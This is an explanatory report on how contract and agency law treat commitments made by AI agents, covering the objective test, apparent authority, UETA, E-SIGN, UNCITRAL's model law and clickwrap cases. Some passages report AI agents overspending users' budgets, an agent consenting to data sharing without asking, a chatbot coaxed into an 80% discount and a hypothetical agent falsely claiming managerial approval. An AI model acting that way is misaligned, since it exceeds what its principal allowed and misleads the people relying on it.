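# Reasonable Reliance on AI Agents in Contract and Agency Law

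## What does it mean to rely on an AI agent's commitment?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as negotiating a price, buying goods or answering customers. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, says businesses can use AI agents for tasks such as handling customer queries and processing refunds. Consumers have begun to use them too. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a payment tool that lets AI agents complete purchases with the user's approval (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

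A quoted price, a promised refund or a placed order is a commitment, and the person who receives it will often act on it. For example, a customer may stop looking at other shops, or a seller may ship the goods. Lawyers call this reliance, and it is reasonable when a sensible person in the same position would have trusted the statement or promise. In this report, the counterparty is the person or business that deals with someone else's AI agent, and the deployer is a business that uses an AI agent to deal with its customers or trading partners. When an AI agent makes a commitment that the person or business using it did not want to make, either that user or the counterparty will usually lose money. Courts decide most such disputes with rules they developed for dealings between people.

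### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract is a promise, or a set of promises, that courts will enforce. The standard summary of US contract law is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, academics and practising lawyers. The Restatement does not bind courts, but judges often cite it as if it were law, according to *Remedies*, an online law course book from Open Casebook.

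*Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reprints the main sections. An ordinary contract needs mutual assent and consideration, which is something each side gives or promises in exchange for what the other gives. The parties usually assent through an offer and an acceptance. A person makes an offer by showing willingness to strike a bargain, in a way that justifies the other person in thinking that saying yes will conclude it. The other person accepts by saying yes in the manner the offer invites.

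Many statements about price are not offers. A statement is only negotiation if the listener knows, or has reason to know, that the speaker intends to give some further approval before the deal is made. For example, "I'll ask whether we can do $8,500" is negotiation, while "I can do $8,500, shall I place the order?" is very probably an offer. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them and what the remedy should be.

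Under contract law's objective test, whether the parties have agreed depends on how a reasonable person would interpret their conduct, regardless of what either of them privately intended. Davis's materials give the example of a buyer who signs an agreement to purchase a condominium, honestly believing that it only reserves the unit. If a contract required a true meeting of minds, a jury that believed the buyer would have to release them. Under the objective test, the buyer loses unless the seller committed fraud or similar misconduct.

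The best-known American statement of the test is Justice Buchanan's opinion in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), from the highest court of Virginia. One night, after both men had been drinking, Lucy bet that Zehmer would not take $50,000 for his farm. Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. Zehmer later said that the agreement was a bluff to make Lucy admit he did not have the money, and that he had whispered this to his wife, but Lucy had not heard him. The two men had discussed the sale for thirty or forty minutes, Zehmer had rewritten the agreement so that his wife could sign too, and it included a term about title. The next day Lucy arranged for his brother to put up half the price, and he then hired a lawyer to check the title. The court held that Zehmer had to sell even if he was joking, because his words and acts would have led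 a reasonable person to think he was serious.

English courts take the same approach. In the nineteenth-century case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, a firm had advertised that it would pay £100 to buyers if its flu remedy failed them, then argued that nobody should have taken the advertisement seriously. The Court of Appeal held that a reasonable reader would have taken it seriously.

*Lucy v. Zehmer* also states a limit on the objective test. A speaker's hidden meaning matters if the other party knows about it. If Lucy had overheard the whisper, he could not have enforced the sale, because the test protects only a listener who reasonably takes the speaker's words at face value.

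The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that judges applying the test to AI agents need not work out whether software has intentions or thoughts, since they infer contractual intention largely from words and acts, and a dispute over an AI agent will usually come with a complete digital record of both. But the test does not settle whose words they are. Zehmer wrote the paper himself, whereas a retailer whose AI agent offers a discount may have had no person involved in the conversation. Before a court can read the offer as the retailer's, it needs a rule of attribution, which treats what a system did as the act of a particular person.

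### Principals, agents and authority

The law of agency governs commitments made through human intermediaries. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. This is in substance the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The word "agent" in "AI agent" implies no legal status. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be a legal agent at common law. It is still convenient to use "principal" for the person on whose behalf an AI agent acts.

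Legal agents can bind their principals in two main ways, through actual authority and apparent authority. Both depend on a reasonable belief that comes from something the principal said or did, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes the principal has given it. For example, a shop clerk whose manager has said "up to 10% off" has actual authority to give 10%. An agent has apparent authority, which some lawyers call ostensible authority (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026), when the counterparty reasonably believes the agent has authority. A private instruction to the clerk therefore limits the clerk's actual authority, but a customer who never heard of it may still be able to hold the shop to a larger discount.

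*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) sets out the rule that a contract is between the counterparty and the principal if the principal's identity is known and the agent has actual or apparent authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that apparent authority puts the risk of an agent acting improperly on the principal because managing appearances is the principal's job. Without this protection, third parties might not want to deal with agents at all.

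According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape an agent's commitment usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. A deployer can make both arguments about an AI agent, and the first is stronger than it would be for a human clerk.

A customer who deals with an AI agent also loses a possible claim against the agent itself. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that legal agents are assumed to warrant that they have the authority they claim, so a customer whose claim against the principal fails may still have one against a human agent. Software owns nothing, and nobody can sue it, so the customer could only try a claim against someone else, such as the company that supplied the system.

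### The routes to protection, and what each one gives

A counterparty who relied on an AI agent can try several legal routes, and the sums at stake vary widely among them. Contract lawyers measure a claimant's interest in three ways, and *Remedies* reproduces an example from the Restatement that shows the difference. A builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, and the work would cost $90,000. The owner backs out after the builder has spent $60,000, none of which the builder can salvage.

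- The expectation interest is what it would take to put the builder where performance would have: the $100,000 price less the $30,000 the builder no longer has to spend, or $70,000.
- The reliance interest is what it would take to put the builder where they would have been with no contract at all, which is the $60,000 already spent.
- The restitution interest is the benefit the owner has received. If the half-finished building is worth $40,000 to the owner, it is $40,000.

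If the owner had backed out on the first day, the expectation interest would have been $10,000 and the other two interests would have been zero. So a person with a binding contract can recover the value of the bargain even if they spent nothing in reliance on it.

A counterparty is therefore best off with a binding contract. A counterparty who establishes apparent authority also gets the promised bargain, because the contract binds the principal even though the agent exceeded its instructions.

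Estoppel rules stop people from going back on something when another person has relied on it. Under the version in agency law, a person who never represented that someone was their agent may still be liable if they intentionally or carelessly caused others to believe it, or if they knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The counterparty must have changed position to their detriment because of the belief. This rule might apply to a deployer who learns that its AI agent is giving unauthorised discounts and leaves it running.

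Another is promissory estoppel, under which a promise can bind without any bargain. The person making the promise should have expected it to lead to action, it must have done so, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. Courts may enforce the promise in full or limit the remedy, so a claimant cannot be sure in advance which they will choose. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* gives an example of a limited remedy from the Restatement. A radio distributor mistakenly tells an applicant that the manufacturer has approved a dealership and will send at least 30 radios. The applicant spends $1,150 getting ready but gets neither the dealership nor the radios. The distributor owes the $1,150 but not the profit on the radios.

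Negligent misrepresentation is a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. The Kansas courts in *Rinehart v Morton Buildings Inc* set out its main elements: someone with a financial interest in a transaction supplies false information to guide others without taking reasonable care, and the recipient reasonably relies on it. The tort fits an AI agent that misdescribes a refund policy better than one that offers too large a discount, because the discount offer arguably states nothing false. A Canadian tribunal applied the tort in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 dispute over a chatbot's description of an airline's fares.

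Damages for a careless misstatement are usually lower than damages for breach of contract. In *BDO Seidman, LLP v. Mindis Acquisition Corporation*, a company had bought a business whose inventory was worth less than its audited accounts showed, and a jury awarded $44 million against the accountants on a benefit-of-the-bargain basis. The Supreme Court of Georgia ordered a new trial in 2003. It held that a careless misstatement entitles the claimant only to out-of-pocket loss, and noted that most American jurisdictions agree.

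Under consumer law, a public authority can act even if no customer sues. The Competition and Markets Authority tells British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or provides it. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It may also have to compensate the affected consumers, who receive none of the fine. A business that relied on another firm's AI agent must generally seek a remedy through the other legal routes.

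### Three cases

**Case A.** A furniture retailer puts an AI agent on its website and instructs it to give discounts of up to 10%. Customers cannot see the instruction. A customer with a $10,000 order asks for a better price, the AI agent offers 15% off, and the customer accepts. The discounted price is $8,500, but the retailer meant to allow no less than $9,000. The retailer refuses to honour the discount.

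Does the offer bind the retailer? A 15% discount on a large furniture order is unremarkable, and nothing in the conversation would have put the customer on guard. But no person at the retailer approved the figure, and the AI agent had express instructions not to offer it. Even with $500 in dispute, the amount the customer can recover depends on whether the claim rests on contract or reliance. With a contract, the customer can claim the difference between $8,500 and what equivalent furniture costs elsewhere. A reliance measure covers only what the customer spent because of the offer, such as $200 for a van they cannot cancel, so a customer who has spent nothing recovers nothing.

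**Case B.** The retailer, the AI agent and the order are the same, but this customer spends an hour coaxing the AI agent into larger and larger discounts until it offers 80% off. The price is $2,000.

Something close to this seems to have happened to a small British business, according to a February 2026 social media post recounted in Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. After an hour of persuasion, the business's chatbot generated a code for 80% off. The code did not work in the ordering system, but the customer still paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The post is the only source, and no court considered the matter. Hinojosa thinks businesses should generally stand behind their chatbots' promises, but finds this dispute easier to resolve because of how the customer behaved.

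The AI agent's words in Case B are as clear as in Case A, and it has broken the same instruction. The cases differ in what the customer could reasonably believe. If the retailer is not bound in Case B, is that because no sensible person would have taken the offer as serious, because no sensible person would have thought the AI agent had authority to make it, or because the customer manipulated the system? And if 15% binds the retailer but 80% does not, does 40% bind it?

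**Case C.** A consumer uses an AI shopping agent to buy goods on their behalf and tells it to spend no more than $500. The agent orders $5,000 of goods from an online seller who doesn't know about the limit.

Here the consumer is the principal and the business is the counterparty. Products now reaching the market include limits of this kind. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) reported that the partnership the two companies announced in June 2026 would let users set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals. A cap inside the payment system could stop the $5,000 order, but a limit given only as an instruction to the AI agent might not. In a study described by Gilbert + Tobin, AI agents shopping for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time.

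Several large banks have warned that consumers who authorise an AI agent to buy for them may have to pay even if the agent misunderstood them, according to *Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report by the Utah broadcaster KSL. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that no rule yet allocates the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but departs from what the user wanted. In Case C, the agent exceeded its spending limit. That should help the consumer, but the seller had no way of knowing about it. If the order binds the consumer, they owe ten times what they agreed to spend, and if it does not, a seller who did nothing wrong may have shipped $5,000 of goods to someone who had not bought them.

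## Can software make a binding contract that no person has reviewed?

In almost all of the United States, software can make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. The main source of the rule is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to the law firm Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it, and New York has its own law. The drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic commerce, such as rules that required a contract to be on paper with a handwritten signature. They published official comments that explain the sections and give examples. Courts can consult these comments, but legislatures enact only the sections.

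UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer their agreement from the circumstances. A customer who bargains with a retailer's AI agent in a chat window and places an order there has almost certainly agreed.

### How UETA treats automated deals

Section 2 of UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without a person's review. Proskauer thinks AI agents arguably meet this definition. They seem to, because it depends on the absence of human review, not on how the program works.

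An automated transaction is one in which people do not ordinarily review what the systems on one or both sides do. One of the drafters' examples is a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier. If the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges the shipment, both sides are automated. If an employee of the supplier reviews the order, only the carmaker's side is automated, but the transaction still counts as an automated one. So does a purchase that a shopper personally approves on a website that takes orders without any employee's involvement.

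Section 9 deals with attribution. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which the other side may prove in any way. The section itself does not mention programs. The link comes from the official comment, where the drafters explain that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which they call the person's tool. They give three examples of an order that counts as a person's own:

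- the person types their name on an emailed purchase order;
- an employee who has authority to do so types it for them;
- a computer that the person has programmed to reorder stock sends an order in their name.

Case A differs from these examples because a furniture retailer's AI agent offers 15% off despite an instruction to stop at 10%. The employee in the example has authority, and the computer orders stock within the limits its owner set. The retailer could argue that an offer outside its limits is not its act. I doubt this would defeat attribution, because the retailer chose the AI agent and put it on its website to make offers, and the drafters' general rule is that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results. But section 9 also provides that the effect of an attributed record depends on the context and on other law. The retailer could therefore accept that the offer was its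 act and still dispute that it was bound.

Under Section 14's first rule on automated transactions, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or "the resulting terms and agreements". This covers Case C, where a consumer's shopping agent places an order through a seller's automated checkout. Under the second rule, a program and a person can form a contract, for example when the person does something they are free to refuse and knows or has reason to know that it will cause the program to complete the deal. The customer in Case A does this by telling the AI agent to place the order at $8,500. The Massachusetts General Court enacted both rules in the model act's words in *Automated transactions; contracts*.

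A business therefore cannot escape a contract merely because nobody there intended that particular deal when the software made it. The drafters explain that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". This reasoning works well for a stock-ordering system, because the company that sets the reorder level wants an order whenever stock falls below it. Proskauer points out that the reasoning is less clear for AI tools. The drafters do not explain what counts as programming, and they seem to assume that the programmer and the user want the same thing. But a developer might build a shopping agent to favour a partner store that charges the user more.

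UETA's drafters wrote it for programs that could act only within preset instructions, but they noted that advances in artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". If that happened, they said, courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

### Federal law and New York

Congress passed its own statute, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Some secondary sources cite section 7001(e) for this rule, but that section is about keeping accurate copies of records.

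The word "solely" in the E-SIGN clause leaves every other objection available, such as the absence of an offer or a mistake about the price. The Act also does not define when an action is legally attributable to someone. An undated essay by the company TinyFish reports that a Senate committee's account of an earlier version of the bill left this question to existing common-law principles. The essay adds that very few disputes have tested the attribution condition since, because conventional software did what someone had specified and attribution was rarely in doubt. A customer suing over an AI agent's offer must therefore establish attribution under some other rule before E-SIGN helps.

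States that adopt UETA may displace E-SIGN's general rules with it, so the federal clause matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA. New York's Electronic Signatures and Records Act neither mentions electronic agents nor prohibits them. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might fill the gap with E-SIGN's clause or look to UETA for guidance. A state appellate court has held that E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic and paper contracts is part of New York law, even for purely local transactions. But that ruling did not concern software acting alone, and Proskauer accepts that the law on electronic agents may be less settled in New York than elsewhere.

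### Is a business responsible for everything its software does?

Courts were holding businesses to the output of their computers long before these statutes. The best-known example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), decided by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, under Kansas law. Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to State Farm's local agent and told the agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when the payment had arrived. State Farm's computer, which had no record of either, issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, about 45 minutes before the accident.

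State Farm waited until 18 November to tell Bockhorst he was not covered. In court it argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover, because the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of a computer process. The Tenth Circuit disagreed. Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the court held that the policy covered the accident.

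The decision is narrower than that sentence suggests, because it rested on waiver, which means intentionally giving up a known right. State Farm's claims staff knew about the accident by 6 October, four days before the company mailed the notice, and the court treated the whole company as knowing what they knew. In Case A, nobody at the retailer knew about the 15% offer when the AI agent made it. The court also assumed that a computer operates only on the information and directions people give it, and it traced the error to omissions by State Farm's employees. An AI agent that departs from an express instruction fits that description less well. However, the court's refusal to let a company reduce its responsibility by automating a task does apply to AI agents.

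Some people objected to strict attribution while UETA was being drafted. TinyFish describes a working-group memorandum to the drafters that proposed treating a program's operations as its user's acts but keeping defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". Kerr's *Spirits in the Material World* examined the proposed attribution rules and recommended an approach based on agency law instead.

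The final text of UETA has no such list of defences, though other rules preserve parts of it. A business whose system is hijacked can show that a hacker sent the message, so sending it was not the business's act. The drafters' comments on section 10, which deals with errors, mostly leave a program's own malfunctions to the general law of mistake. Whether lack of authority is a defence depends on how far agency law applies to software. No other rule obviously preserves the defence of unpredictable operation, which would matter most for AI agents. Deployers know that their AI agents will sometimes do things nobody predicted. If unpredictability could defeat attribution, a deployer could raise it against almost any promise it regretted, and customers could not tell which offers were safe to accept.

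Virginia has a less strict rule for contracts involving computer information, such as software licences, because it adopted a separate model statute for them, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), a contract "is formed" when the dealings between two electronic agents amount to one side accepting the other's offer. Courts can still grant a remedy if those dealings resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like", but the rule for an electronic agent dealing with a person has no equivalent clause.

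This arrangement separates whether there is a contract from whether it would be fair to enforce it as it stands, so a judge can adjust the outcome while still recognizing the contract. But the section does not define an electronic mistake. A misplaced decimal point caused by a software fault presumably qualifies. It is much less clear that the term covers an excessive discount that a program, working normally, gave in response to a good argument. UCITA would not apply to the furniture in Case A anyway.

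The most recent model statute is firmer about unexpected behaviour. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but the law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and a court may not deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

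The guide published with the text lists factors for deciding who that person is, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited from the action (UNCITRAL, 2025). All three point to the retailer in Case A, even if another company built the AI agent and runs it. UNCITRAL expected this arrangement to be common, whereas in its earlier texts it assumed that the parties or people working for them would program or operate the systems. The Model Law does not affect any claim the user may have against the supplier.

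Article 7 is strict about attribution because it decides little else. UNCITRAL describes attribution as identifying the person "behind" an output, and leaves the consequences to other law. A deployer can still plead mistake, for example, and countries may add an optional article limiting reliance on some unexpected actions. I think this answers the objectors better than allowing a defence of unpredictable operation. A court can then consider what the customer knew or should have known, whereas a ruling that the offer was nobody's act would end the case before that question came up.

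### What the statutes leave open

Section 14 of UETA provides that a contract "may be formed" by electronic agents, but not that one is formed whenever two programs exchange messages or a customer talks to a chatbot. The drafters wrote in their introduction that the actions of machines will bind the people who use them, but they also warned there that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute" and leaves the substantive rules of contract unaffected.

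A court still has to find an offer, an acceptance, consideration and sufficiently definite terms. The statutes ensure only that a clear offer, like the one in Case A, does not fail merely because software wrote it.

UETA also leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. Virginia's UCITA adds that if a person supplies a term while dealing with an electronic agent, the term does not count if the person had reason to know that the program could not react to it. For example, a buyer who types "I accept, with free upgrades for life" into the comments box of an ordinary order form gets no free upgrades. An AI agent may be able to read that sentence and reply to it, so the same buyer would have less reason to think the agent could not react. The rule was written for simple software, and it could give a business much less protection if the business replaces its order form with an AI agent.

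### When an AI agent clicks "I agree"

Most online sellers have standard terms, which customers who use AI agents may never see. Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy a replacement water filter. The agent finds one, ticks a box marked "I agree to the Terms of Sale" and pays. The terms make the purchase a monthly subscription and require disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court. Do those terms bind the shopper?

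If the shopper had ticked the box in person, a court would ask whether the page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and whether the shopper then did something that showed agreement. According to Proskauer's 2026 review of recent cases, courts often enforce clickwrap, in which the user must tick a box or press a button marked "I agree". They are much less willing to enforce browsewrap, in which a site links to its terms and treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. A third design falls between these two, with a notice that pressing another button, such as "Purchase", also means accepting the terms.

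Small details of layout can decide these cases:

- In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, the Eleventh Circuit held in 2026 that a video subscriber had not agreed to arbitration. The link to the terms was in small grey text below two large red buttons.
- In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, decided the same year, the Sixth Circuit enforced an arbitration clause. The notice was directly below the button and the link was in a contrasting blue, though the court called the question of conspicuousness close.
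- In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a Pennsylvania federal court held in May 2026 that clicking "Continue" on an old screen did not bind three users, because the screen did not tell them what would count as agreement. Two of them had later clicked "I agree" on a clearer screen, and the court sent their claims to arbitration.
- In *Skaggs v. X.ai*, the court rejected a sign-up notice partly because its font was "timid in both size and color", as Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, recounts.

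The party that wants to enforce the terms has to prove agreement. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent*, an electronic act of assent under UETA must be logically connected to the agreement, and the person must have intended to agree.

In the water filter example, the click is very probably the shopper's act under UETA, because the AI agent is the shopper's tool. Agreement to the basic purchase is also easy to find, since the shopper asked for a filter. The other terms are harder, because the tests for notice depend on what a reasonable person looking at a screen would see. Software that reads a page's underlying code may have no trouble with small grey text. An AI agent could also read all of the terms in seconds, which few human shoppers do, and still not mention the subscription to its user.

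One approach would be to bind a shopper who sent software to the terms if the page would have given a human shopper enough notice. This seems to me the most likely result for a clear "I agree" box. Otherwise, shoppers could avoid unwelcome terms by having an AI agent click for them. This result also fits section 14 of UETA, which allows for contracts whose terms no individual has reviewed.

Another approach would be to consider what the shopper personally had a chance to see, which was nothing. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, argues that this could help consumers who claim that a term is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Courts usually reject such claims about online terms, partly because the user could have read the terms and chose to proceed. That reason is weaker if the user never saw the page. Patel still expects courts to be reluctant to find terms unconscionable,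 since the terms are no more one-sided when an AI agent accepts them. Notice also matters in English law. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) explains that a seller's terms bind an online buyer only if the seller sufficiently drew the buyer's attention to them before the contract was made.

Patel also points out that an act other than the click may be the one that matters. The shopper gave an instruction, perhaps weeks earlier, and may have chosen general settings or authorised a payment. Each of these might be evidence of agreement to something different. An instruction to buy a filter shows willingness to buy one on roughly normal terms, but not to buy one every month. The more freedom an AI agent has to choose sellers and products, the harder it is to treat the shopper as having agreed to whatever legal terms came with its choice. I therefore expect a court to enforce the arbitration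 clause more readily than the subscription, because the subscription changes what the shopper is buying.

AI agents do accept things their users have not asked for. TinyFish describes a controlled study, accepted for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent concluded that it had to consent to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising, and it consented without asking the user.

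Sellers can reduce the uncertainty by how they design their checkouts. Patel recommends deciding in advance which event counts as acceptance, keeping a copy of the exact terms in force at that moment, and asking the user to confirm high-risk choices. A seller that takes orders directly from other programs, without a web page, will have good evidence that an order was placed but much weaker evidence that anyone agreed to its standard terms. Businesses that trade regularly with each other can avoid the problem by signing a framework agreement that sets the terms for all later automated orders.

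No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI agent's click on "I agree" binds its user to the terms behind it. The closest recent American ruling, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned a claim under a federal anti-hacking statute. Amazon sued over an AI assistant that shops on its site for users, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August because, as the law firm Bristows explains, Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity itself had "accessed" Amazon's computers, as the statute required. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and treated the user as responsible for its actions. This resembles the view UETA's drafters took in 1999, but the court did not have to decide which terms a user accepts through such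 a tool. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) cautions that the ruling depended on how this particular assistant worked and does not protect AI companies from contract claims.

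## Does apparent authority apply to an AI agent?

Apparent authority probably does apply to an AI agent in substance, although the leading American statement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent. Statutes such as UETA determine whose act an AI agent's offer is, but not whether a retailer can disown an offer it had told the AI agent never to make. When a human agent makes such an offer, courts apply the rules on authority. Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether those rules also apply to software.

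### What the counterparty has to show

Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has apparent authority when the counterparty reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to a manifestation by the principal. A manifestation is words or conduct that convey something to other people.

A principal often makes the manifestation just by giving someone a job. Barnes (2021) quotes an 1891 article in which Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that when a principal employs an agent, "the public understand him to have given the agent certain powers". A company that appoints a purchasing manager lets suppliers assume that the manager can do what purchasing managers usually do.

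In Case A, a furniture retailer's AI agent offers 15% off although the retailer has privately limited it to 10%. The retailer put the agent on its own website and let it discuss prices and take orders, so a customer who infers that it can agree a price is relying on what the retailer did. The limits of that inference are less clear, because suppliers know roughly what a purchasing manager can do, but shoppers have no settled idea of what a retailer's AI agent can do. A court would probably compare the agent with a salesperson in the same role, who might well offer 15% off a $10,000 order but would be very unlikely to offer 80%.

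Apparent authority can outlast actual authority because, under section 3.11, it ends only when the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Suppose the retailer let its AI agent give discounts of up to 20% until Sunday night, then cut the limit to 10%. A regular customer who got 18% off last week would have good reason to trust a similar offer on Monday.

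### The English version

The leading English case is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A property company had four directors, and its articles required all four for a quorum. One of them, Kapoor, ran the business as if he were managing director, although the board had never appointed him, and he hired a firm of architects. When the architects sued for their fees, the company argued that Kapoor had no authority to hire them. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay because the other directors had known what Kapoor was doing and had let him do it, and a managing director would normally have the power to hire architects.

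Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for apparent authority. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, restated them in 2019:

- someone represented to the counterparty that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract for the company;
- whoever made the representation had actual authority to manage the business, either generally or for this kind of contract;
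- the representation led the counterparty to make the contract;
- nothing in the company's constitution prevented it from making such a contract or from delegating the power to make it.

The condition about actual authority could matter for AI agents if, for example, a marketing trainee connects a chatbot to a shop's website without permission. The trainee has no authority to manage the business, so a customer would need to show that the shop's managers knew about the chatbot and left it running, much as Kapoor's fellow directors knew what he was doing and let him continue. Case A is easier because the retailer itself deployed the AI agent.

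### Why an agent cannot vouch for itself

Under both the American and the English rules, the counterparty's belief must come from something the principal did. Otherwise, anyone could bind a stranger merely by claiming to be the stranger's agent. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* provides that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

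The Privy Council applied this rule in *East Asia v PT Satria* (2019), an appeal from Bermuda. East Asia was a holding company with three directors. Its only asset was its shares in a company that owned the rights to a geothermal site in Bali. In February 2015 one director, Joenoes, signed an agreement to sell the shares to PT Satria, an Indonesian energy company. The price was $2 million, payable only once the last unit of an unbuilt power plant began operating. The agreement also provided for Joenoes and a second director to receive more than $500,000 that they said the Bali company owed them. The third director did not know about the agreement.

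PT Satria argued that East Asia had let the two men run its business and conduct its negotiations, and had therefore presented them as having authority to sell. The Privy Council disagreed, because running the daily business did not imply a power to sell the company's only asset, and PT Satria had read the bye-laws, which left that decision to the board. PT Satria's director testified that he had never seen a document authorising the sale and had gone ahead because he trusted Joenoes, but Joenoes's word could not enlarge his own authority.

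In Case B, a customer coaxes the retailer's AI agent into offering 80% off. Suppose the agent also writes that it has authority to offer that discount. Under the reasoning in *East Asia*, this statement does not strengthen the customer's case. A banner on the home page inviting shoppers to haggle with the agent would strengthen it somewhat, because the retailer put the banner there.

The Privy Council recognised one qualification, from its earlier decision in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012). A principal may present an agent as the person who passes on decisions, even if the agent has no power to make them. Suppose the AI agent writes that a manager has approved 40% off, when no manager has. If the retailer had told customers that the AI agent would refer unusual requests to staff and report back, the customer could argue that the retailer had presented the AI agent as the one that passes on staff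 decisions.

### When the counterparty should ask questions

A counterparty does not usually have to investigate an agent's authority. Fountain Court Chambers' *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) explains that a bank need not verify a clear payment instruction from an agent with apparent authority. The bank must withhold payment and check only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is trying to defraud the customer.

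Judges have disagreed about what a counterparty must do when the facts look suspicious. In the *Akai* case (2010), Hong Kong's highest court held that a bank could rely on apparent authority unless its belief was dishonest or irrational, which included recklessness and turning a blind eye. The court reasoned that business people should be able to rely on what others tell them. East Asia argued for a stricter test, under which counterparties lose their protection if they fail to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made. The choice of test can decide a case, as the Bermuda Court of Appeal showed when it found that PT Satria would pass the lenient test but fail the strict one.

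The Privy Council preferred the strict test, although it had already found no apparent authority and so did not need to choose. It reasoned that a counterparty must reasonably rely on the principal's representation, and that someone who ignores good reasons for doubt is hardly relying reasonably. PT Satria had several reasons to doubt, including the sale of the company's only asset and the personal benefit to the two directors. The American rule should usually lead to the same result, because section 2.03 protects only a reasonable belief.

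Nothing in Case A calls for an inquiry. Case B does, but asking the AI agent whether it is sure is not enough, for the same reason that PT Satria could not rely on Joenoes's assurances. The Bermuda court thought it relevant that proof of the board's approval would have been "neither difficult, expensive or time consuming" to produce. If a deployer gives customers no way to reach a person, checking is difficult, and a court should expect customers to do less of it. That might help a customer who accepted an offer of 30% off, but it would not make an offer of 80% off believable.

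### Estoppel and ratification

In earlier American law, a catch-all doctrine called inherent agency power sometimes bound a principal whose agent had neither actual nor apparent authority. The 2006 Restatement dropped this doctrine, so a counterparty who cannot establish either kind of authority must now rely mainly on estoppel or ratification.

Estoppel under section 2.05 can make a principal liable for staying silent. For example, a reseller might run a chatbot that it presents as the furniture retailer's own. If the retailer finds out and warns nobody, it may be liable to a customer who then pays the reseller a deposit. But the customer must have changed position to their detriment, which section 2.03 does not require. Section 2.05 also makes only the principal liable, so the retailer could not use it to hold the customer to the purchase, whereas apparent authority produces a contract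 that binds both sides.

English judges treat apparent authority as a kind of estoppel, but entering into the contract counts as enough reliance. The Ninth Circuit instruction requires detrimental reliance even for apparent agency. A customer in Case A who accepted the discount but spent nothing could meet the English and Restatement tests, but might have difficulty persuading a jury that followed the Ninth Circuit instruction.

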